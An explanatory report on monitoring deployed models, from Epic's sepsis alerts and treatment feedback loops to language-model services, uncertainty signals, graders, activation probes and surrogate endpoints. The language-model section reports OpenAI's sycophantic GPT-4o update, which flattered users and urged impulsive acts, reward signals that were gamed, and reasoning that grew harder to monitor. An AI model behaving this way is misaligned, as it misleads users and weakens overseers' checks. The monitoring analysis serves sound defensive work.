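Epic had reported much better performance. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Even with complete records, the model's measured accuracy depends on how evaluators define the label.

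### What a rise in alerts can reveal

The number of alerts is an attractive proxy signal for a model's failure because a hospital can count them the same day. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic model's alerts before and during the first wave of COVID-19, including at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9% of patients set off an alert. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or about 21%.

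Part of the rise came from a smaller denominator, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients away. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced 953 alerts, or 14%, so their absence accounts for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from a change in how the model scored similar patients.

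An increase in sepsis probably doesn't fully explain the rise in alerts, because the number of alerts from a weak model depends only slightly on how many patients have sepsis. The next table uses invented rates that roughly match the totals. The first row describes the period before the pandemic, and each of the other rows could explain the rise.

| Situation | Patients with sepsis | Flagged, among those with sepsis | Flagged, among the rest | All patients flagged | Alerts that are correct |
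|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 18% |
| More sepsis | 52% | 33% | 8% | 21% | 82% |
| Sicker patients without sepsis | 5% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 8% |
| Scores no longer related to sepsis | 5% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 5% |

More than half of all patients would need to have sepsis for this to be the only cause. In the other two cases, most of the additional alerts are false. If staff reviewed the records of 50 flagged patients, they would find about 41 real cases in the second row but only two to four in the last two rows. To tell the last two rows apart, they would also have to check unflagged patients for sepsis.

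The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. The explanations can therefore overlap, because a sicker mix of patients may also make the model less accurate.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts don't establish which explanation is right. The counts do show that the alerts had become a heavier burden, and the University of Michigan had paused them in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. But the counts and complaints are weak evidence that the model had failed, since more correct alerts would also have increased both. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19.

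Alert counts also miss some failures. If the model in the first row flagged 10% of patients with sepsis instead of 33%, the share of all patients it flagged would fall only from 9% to 8%.

A change in how long patients stay can also affect the count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) studied a later version of the model and found that 13.6% of predictions in a patient's first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with about 2% to 3% afterwards. A hospital that starts discharging patients sooner makes a larger share of its predictions in those first hours, so the share that reach the threshold will rise even if nothing is wrong.

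### The second version and labels made from orders

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It is an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

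| Measure, range across the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Alerts that were correct | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better everywhere, but most of its alerts were still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* similarly reported an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one across 31,951 hospital stays. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

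The second version still depends on what clinicians do. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), its inputs include medicines given, procedures and nurses' assessments. Its scores are also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The accuracy figures don't cover these patients, whom the model could not have helped.

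The labels depend on clinicians too. The study counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient's organs had begun to fail and staff had taken a culture to look for infection and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may lead a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, such as heart disease. The study would then count the patient as having sepsis and the false alert as correct.

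The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the second version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. However, those earlier alerts could have inflated the historical rate as well, which makes the unchanged rate weaker evidence.

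### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

Alerts can also make a model look worse than it is, because successful treatment prevents the outcome the model predicted. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain the problem using a sepsis system called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System). TREWS estimates a patient's chance of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, if the patient receives only standard care. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner, and earlier research found that it reduced organ failure and deaths in hospital.

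The review *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* also suggests that alerts can change outcomes. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals used alerts, though other improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody acted on the alerts. The model's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 40%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. Only 20 of the 100 flagged patients then develop sepsis, so the measured precision is 20%, even though the predictions are as good as before. If another 20 cases occur among the 900 unflagged patients, the share of all cases that the model appears to catch also falls, from 67% (40 of 60) to 50% (20 of 40).

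The same process can hide a real failure. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 25 of its 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors notice the false alerts, stop acting on most alerts and prevent only 5 cases. The records again show 20 cases, and the measured precision is still 20%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the first effect by altering the records used to test a published hospital model. They assumed that alerts led to more treatment and that treatment prevented some of the predicted outcomes. The model's AUC appeared lower the more often doctors acted and the better the treatment worked, although the model's predictions never changed. A hospital that relied on AUC might therefore abandon a model that was helping patients.

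### Remedies and what they assume

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) represent the problem as a causal diagram in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, but the same diagram fits sepsis. The patient's condition influences the prediction, the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome. The prediction also influences the treatment, as do other factors, such as how accurate the model has recently seemed. The treatment influences the outcome.

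The hospital wants to know what would have happened to flagged patients without the extra treatment, but it can observe this only for those who didn't receive it. The next table lists five workarounds. The first comes from the 2022 paper on TREWS, the next three from the 2023 paper and the last from Ansari and colleagues.

| Remedy | Assumption it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check only untreated patients, comparing those with similar predicted risks | Doctors' choices don't depend on unrecorded signs of risk, or the bias from such signs stays constant | Doctors get better at spotting who is in danger |
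| Choose treatment at random, with known probabilities | Every patient has some chance of each treatment | Doctors refuse to leave a patient's care to chance |
| Reweight patients by their estimated chance of treatment | The records explain doctors' choices, and every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated | Doctors treat everyone with an alert |
| Compare outcomes with the risk predicted for the treatment each patient received | The records explain doctors' choices | The model was inaccurate for a small group from the start |
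| Estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back | The estimate of the treatment's effect is right, and the model influences care only through its alerts | Doctors also react to scores below the alert threshold |

To see how the first remedy works, suppose doctors treat 60 of the 100 flagged patients. If they choose whom to treat using no information beyond the model's score, about 16 of the 40 untreated patients will develop sepsis, which gives the correct precision of 40%. This condition on how doctors choose is called *conditional exchangeability*.

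But doctors also notice signs that the model doesn't use, so they probably treat the patients in most danger. Suppose 30 of the 60 treated patients would have developed sepsis without treatment, but only 10 of the 40 untreated patients do. Precision measured on the untreated patients is then 25%, 15 points below the true 40%. If that gap stays constant, the hospital can still detect a change, because a fall from 25% to 15% among untreated patients means a real fall from 40% to 30%. But if doctors get better at choosing whom to treat, the measured precision falls even though the model hasn't changed, which causes a false alarm.

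The hospital should also compare patients with similar predicted risks. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so a model's overall error rate among them can change just because doctors start treating more people.

Feng and colleagues tested this remedy in simulations. Their monitor took longer to detect the failure when the model's accuracy fell mainly among high-risk patients and doctors trusted the model too much, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Hardly any high-risk patients remained untreated, so there was little data to reveal the failure. When accuracy fell equally at both ends of the risk scale, doctors' trust made little difference to the speed of detection.

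The researchers also applied the monitor to past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. With a 20% limit on false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 and estimated that the change had begun around May. By then the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm didn't identify the cause. When the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, the monitor detected no change.

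Randomizing treatment requires the weakest assumptions. If doctors leave 20 of 100 flagged patients untreated at random, about 8 of the 20 will develop sepsis, giving an estimated precision of 40%. With so few patients, the standard error is 11 percentage points. Withholding alerts at random has a similar purpose, but Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model, patients without alerts may receive worse care.

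In the 2023 paper's simulations, Feng and colleagues found that random treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients who received extra care, but slowed it down when the change affected those who did not. The monitor that compared outcomes with the risk predicted for the treatment each patient received was consistently the best at detecting a decline. A monitor that ignored treatment was fastest when the whole population changed, partly because doctors' responses had already lowered the measured precision before anything went wrong, but it was among the slowest in other cases.

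The last remedy corrects the measured precision directly. In the notation of Ansari and colleagues,

$$\text{true precision} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

where *P(D | A)* is the observed share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, *P(A)* the share of patients flagged, and *CE(M)* the change in the overall sepsis rate that the model causes. In the example, the model prevents 20 cases among 1,000 patients, so *CE(M)* is −0.02, and the true precision is 0.2 + 0.02/0.1 = 40%.

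A hospital can't count the cases it has prevented, so it has to estimate *CE(M)* from the effect of treatment. Suppose 5% of patients received early treatment before the model was introduced and 10% do now, and treatment lowers recipients' risk by 40 percentage points on average. The extra treatment then lowers the overall rate by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, as required. If the hospital instead estimates the treatment effect at 20 points, the corrected precision is 30%, and a model that has not declined still appears to have done so.

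*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change their own outcomes, also lists a method for testing whether the model or something else caused a shift in the data. A hospital could use such a test to find out whether it needs a correction of this kind. But Ansari and colleagues' formula doesn't yet apply to the Epic model, because it assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while Epic's software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes.

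## Signals of failure in language-model services

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, which writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. People ask it for anything from a birthday poem to a database repair, and many of these requests have no single right answer. The company that runs the chatbot therefore often can't settle whether an answer was good, whereas a hospital can decide whether a patient had sepsis once it has chosen a definition, even though definitions differ between hospitals. Research and company reports in this area are about detecting a model's failures, not predicting outcomes.

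### What counts as a failure

A lender can calculate its model's error rate once the loans have matured. For a chatbot, someone first has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer names the flaw bluntly, another names it after some praise, and a third contains only praise. Most people would call the third answer a failure, but the user may like it best.

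Even for factual questions, *hallucination* can mean a false statement, inconsistent reasoning or an uncertain answer, depending on the researcher. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it as a confident wrong answer. The NIST report lists a lack of ground truth among the barriers to monitoring, and this is partly because researchers disagree on what to measure.

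The way people use a service also changes quickly. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account by the team behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex, describes users connecting more outside tools to it over a period of weeks. Tests written for simpler set-ups may not cover the new ones.

Companies that run language-model services also keep changing them. The best-documented failures came from these changes, not from distribution shift. Users' requests could have stayed the same, so a monitor that tracked only inputs would have missed these failures.

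### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

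| Signal | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would have reduced the random error in the ratings, but it probably wouldn't have helped, because people can like an answer that is bad for them.

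The testers were right, but their impressions were vague, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't estimate this signal's false-alarm rate. The company has since promised to block launches on the basis of such impressions, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add a test for sycophancy and, for some launches, an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

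### When a signal becomes a training target

OpenAI had also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT to help train the April update. OpenAI uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a new reward signal based on those ratings.

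OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

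A thumbs-down is a useful signal because it usually means that something went wrong. Training on users' ratings can weaken this signal, for example if it makes the model more flattering.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 70% | 60% |
| Good answers that get a thumbs-up | 80% | 85% |
| Bad answers that get a thumbs-up | 30% | 80% |
| All answers that get a thumbs-up | 65% | 83% |
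| Thumbs-down answers that are bad | 60% | 47% |

The share of answers with a thumbs-up rises by 18 percentage points while the share of good answers falls by 10. The ratings also become less informative about individual answers. Before the change, a thumbs-down raised the chance that an answer was bad from 30% to 60%, but afterwards it raises that chance only from 40% to 47%.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In the old data, ratings varied mostly because some answers were better than others. But training favours anything that raises the rating, and flattery may be easier to learn than good advice. OpenAI's trial with users also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had used to train the update. An operator who wants an independent check has to keep some signals out of training.

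OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had created a reward signal to encourage the style of a "Nerdy" personality that it offered for ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company later audited, the reward scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers to the same problem that did not.

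Users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. They found that its use had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, a problem that no falling test score had revealed. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, so goblins were almost 80 times as common there as elsewhere. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, which OpenAI attributes partly to its reuse of model-written text in later training.

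### Anthropic's three server faults

User ratings didn't reveal the fault in GPT-4o because users liked the fault. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models disliked the responses they were getting, but the company's tests didn't show why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

One fault sent short requests to servers configured for very long ones. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. During this period, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

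Another fault occasionally made the model choose tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The last fault, in a compiler, could make the system discard the most probable token. Anthropic doesn't say what share of traffic either fault affected.

The company says its evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To see how noise can hide a decline, suppose a model passes 80% of test tasks normally and 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the fall is too small to detect. About 250,000 tasks would be needed for the fall to be twice the standard error. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the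 pass rate falls by 3.2 points, which 1,000 tasks would probably reveal.

Such a test works only if its requests pass through the same servers as users' requests. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the reports had become frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but the company didn't immediately connect the two.

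The reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms. Once one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages from the same user were likely to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. A count of bad answers per user would show this pattern, but an average over all requests hides it. Engineers also had trouble reproducing the faults because privacy rules limited their access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported.

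### Complaints about Claude Code and Codex

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, identifies three causes.

| Change | Dates | Evidence before release | What emerged later |
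|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter delays | Users said the tool felt less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn, making the tool forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing | A 3% drop on one of a broader set of evaluations |

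Anthropic knew that the first change would make results slightly worse and thought the shorter delays were worth it, but many users disagreed. A better test of coding ability could not have resolved that disagreement, which was about how to weigh speed against quality.

The bug in the second change appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments also made it hard for staff to reproduce. Each deletion prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. This side effect was easier to measure, because the company could have monitored, without grading any answers, how often stored work went unused.

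At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems users reported. Anthropic says the fixes were made possible by users who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples. One reproducible example can be more useful than many low ratings because engineers can run it on different versions of the software to find where the result changes.

A rise in complaints doesn't always have one large cause. When complaints increased around the launch of a new Codex model in September 2025, OpenAI's main product figures and its staff's experience showed no obvious decline. After a week of full-time investigation, Tibo and his colleagues had found several smaller problems but no single cause. One bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

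The team also used *retention*, whether people kept using the tool, as a proxy signal. They trained models to predict hourly retention from details such as the software version, time of day and type of hardware. Some older hardware did slightly worse on direct tests, and the retention analysis gave this result some support, so the team removed that hardware.

Part of the trouble came from changes in how people used Codex. More sessions were reaching the limit on how much text the model can process at once, at which point the system replaces the conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance declined as a session accumulated more summaries. More people were also using Codex, and using it more often. Complaints tend to double when sessions double, even if the service is just as good, so complaints per session are a better signal than total complaints.

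These cases probably make complaints look more reliable than they are. Companies are more likely to publish an investigation that found faults than one that found nothing, and all the technical details come from the companies. Still, complaints repeatedly led companies to faults that tests had missed. Complaints are a reason to investigate, and a lack of them is weak evidence that a service is working properly, especially when users enjoy the fault.

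### Setting an alarm threshold on different questions

Other signals are available as soon as a model has answered, including its token probabilities, its internal activations, disagreement between its repeated answers, and a verdict from a model acting as grader. Researchers usually test these signals on questions with known answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the signals detect flattery or bad personal advice.

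*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of these signals as alarms for wrong answers. The study used 500 labelled questions to choose a threshold that would catch a given share of wrong answers, such as 80%. It then applied that threshold to 1,000 trivia questions and measured the gap between the share caught and the target. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, over all targets from 0% to 100%.

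| Signal | Llama-3-8B, threshold from trivia | Llama-3-8B, threshold from mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, threshold from trivia | GPT-4o-mini, threshold from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 3.0 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement between answers) | 3.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| The model's grade of its own answer | 3.5 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Activation classifier | 4.6 | 14.2 | – | – |

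With a gap of 25 points, an operator who expects to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 55%. A threshold from another set of factual questions usually gave a smaller gap than one from mathematics. For the activation classifier, the factual-question threshold gave a gap of only 2.9 points.

A small gap shows only that a signal's threshold behaves as expected, not that the signal is good at finding errors. Flagging half of all answers at random would catch about half of the wrong ones on any dataset, so the gap would be almost zero. The results also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which Bakman and colleagues used to decide whether each answer matched the known correct one. Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

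### Token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The simplest signal averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the *n* tokens in an answer:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

A low average token probability suggests that the answer may be wrong, much as low average confidence does for an image classifier. This signal takes almost no extra computation to obtain, but it reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. If a model is equally likely to answer "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", the first token has a probability of only 50% even though both answers name the same city.

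Training can also weaken the relation between probability and correctness. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) cites earlier research which found that training on human preferences often harms calibration. Its own results agree with studies that found the same for step-by-step reasoning.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusted confidence scores on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them in others. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for a method based on agreement between answers. A variant that used token probabilities to estimate agreement did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics changed. This suggests that the relation between token probabilities and agreement varies between datasets.

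Instructions can also shift the probabilities. When Bakman and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation, the signals became less accurate, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. A company that changes its chatbot's standing instructions may therefore need to reset its alarm thresholds. Outside customers may be unable to use some of these signals. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that token-level entropy, a related measure, requires the full list of probabilities, which commercial services may not provide.

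### Disagreement between repeated answers

One way around the problem of wording is to ask the same question several times and compare the meanings of the answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that looks for contradictions between sampled answers. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues showed that *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the meanings vary, could detect some hallucinations, including on questions unlike those seen before. Later that year, other researchers trained classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations with less computation.

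*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, calculates semantic entropy as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a separate language model to check which answers imply each other, and group those that do.
3. Weight each answer by its probability, scaled so that the weights add up to 1, and add up the weights in each group to get *p_c*. If the probabilities are missing, weight all answers equally.
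4. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and all answers have equal weight. If nine answers name Canberra and one names Sydney, the entropy is 0.33. If the answers split 4, 3 and 3 among three cities, it rises to 1.09. If all ten name Sydney, the entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong. The method therefore misses mistakes the model makes consistently, just as disagreement between two image classifiers misses mistakes they share.

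Entropy also raises false alarms on open-ended requests. If ten requests for a café name produce ten different suggestions, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30 even though nothing is wrong. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one.

Semantic entropy can become useless as a signal when a task is too hard for the model. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it had an AUC of 0.70 on one dataset (0.5 is no better than guessing). On another dataset, where almost every answer was wrong, the AUC was 0.46, with an uncertainty of about 0.04, so semantic entropy no longer distinguished the few correct answers from the rest. An operator might most want an alarm in this situation.

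More broadly, these methods may detect the wrong thing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* retested 14 hallucination detectors on two models. Most mainly measured expressed uncertainty, giving higher scores to answers such as "I don't know" than to confident errors. If an update replaced confident mistakes with admissions of ignorance, the average score would rise and could set off an alarm, even though the service had improved. Meaning-based and activation-based signals also suited different kinds of confident error, which a single overall score hides.

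### Model graders

A *model grader* is a language model that receives a question, an answer, and instructions on what to check, then returns a verdict. Unlike semantic entropy, it can assess open-ended qualities such as flattery or rudeness. The operator can change what it checks by rewriting the instructions.

In the comparison of thresholds, each model graded its own answers. It was given the question, several sampled answers and its final answer, and judged whether the final answer was true. This signal had the largest gap in the table for both models when the threshold came from mathematics. A model that has learned something false may also judge it true when grading.

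A separate grader may not share the model's mistake, but it can still be unreliable on new data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested graders based on Gemini models. The graders had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than a model's errors, but every test set differed from the data used for training and for setting thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did about as well as the best small classifiers trained for the task, while the cheaper Flash Lite did worse. Eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement.

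A change in a model's writing style can also mislead a grader. If the new style causes the grader to flag more good answers, the share of flagged answers rises just as it would if more answers were bad. As with the sepsis alerts, someone has to check a sample by hand to find out which has happened.

Some monitors also read a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

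### Classifiers trained on internal activations

While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, or *activations*, for each token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong or a request is harmful. The simplest probe multiplies the activations *x_j* of each token by learned weights *w* and averages the results:

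$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the best probes matched the larger graders at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

However, probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. One reason may be that averaging over all tokens dilutes high scores from a few. Suppose ten revealing tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and an average above zero sets off the alarm. In a text of 20 tokens, the average is 2 and the alarm goes off. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same ten tokens leave the average at −0.94, so the alarm does not go off.

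A more complex probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, instead raised too many alarms on long texts. Kramár and colleagues did better with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead of an average over the whole text. Training directly on long texts worked about as well but took more than ten times the resources. The new probes still performed poorly under some other shifts, including conversations with several turns, and the researchers concluded that a probe also needs varied training data.

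A probe depends on the model whose activations it reads. A new version may represent the same text differently, so the operator should at least retest the probe after each update. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, so a probe on it would have needed at least five retests in that time. Outside customers can't use a probe at all if they can't see the activations.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining requests to the grader. When about 8% of requests went to the grader, the combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the uncertainty was large. Bakman and colleagues found that averaging several signals improved the detection of wrong answers. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability, averaging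 its token probabilities with its semantic entropy won't reveal the mistake, because both signals indicate that the answer is right.

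## Choosing a proxy and correcting it with a few labels

A company that runs a chatbot may have a dozen possible signals of failure but can afford to have people check only a few hundred answers a month. It has to decide which signals to trust and how to use the checks. Medical statisticians have studied the choice of proxy for decades, because a drug trial can take many years to show whether patients live longer. Their work, and the research on product experiments that draws on it, is about predicting outcomes. The methods for correcting a proxy with labels apply to any average, including a model's error rate.

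### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier or easier measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of blood pressure. Lowering blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but trials had shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood-pressure drugs only had to show that the drugs lowered it.

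Other surrogates have misled doctors. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress those heartbeats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs against a placebo in 1,498 patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial ended early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death.

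An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| | Placebo | Drug that only suppresses irregular heartbeats | Drug that also damages the heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with irregular heartbeats | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths among these patients | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Deaths among the other patients | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Deaths among all patients | 7% | 5.2% | 11.2% |

In every column, patients with irregular heartbeats die more often than patients without them. Both drugs reduce irregular heartbeats equally, but one lowers the death rate and the other raises it. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls the harmful case the *surrogate paradox*.

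In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that the harmful drug fails. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome as well. For this, the surrogate must predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's whole effect on it. In simplified form, the second condition is

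$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

where *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. Once you know whether a patient has irregular heartbeats, learning which drug the patient took should not change the chance of death. With the harmful drug, it changes that chance from 10% to 16%.

For a deployed model, an update or a shift corresponds to the treatment. In the invented chatbot example, 60% of the answers rated thumbs-down were bad before the update and 47% were bad after it. The ratings therefore did not meet Prentice's criterion, although a thumbs-down was still a sign of a bad answer.

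*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a surrogate can meet the criterion for one treatment and fail it for another. Statisticians therefore also ask whether treatments that change the surrogate more tend to change the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that surrogates usually pass when researchers compare individual patients, but less often when they compare whole trials.

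Ellenberg describes how a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts how HIV disease will develop. But in a large trial of zidovudine in people without symptoms, the drug changed the count and had no effect on progression or deaths. An operator who checks only whether answers that draw complaints are worse than other answers could be misled in the same way. Complaints can detect failures only if they rise in the months when the error rate rises.

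### What makes a good proxy in past experiments

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) compared proxies across 307 experiments on an online recommendation system. In each experiment, some users received a new version of the product and others did not. The effect on the long-term outcome was slow and noisy to measure, so the company used short-term metrics as proxies.

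The researchers define the quality of a proxy as the correlation, across experiments, between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\operatorname{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi/\operatorname{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

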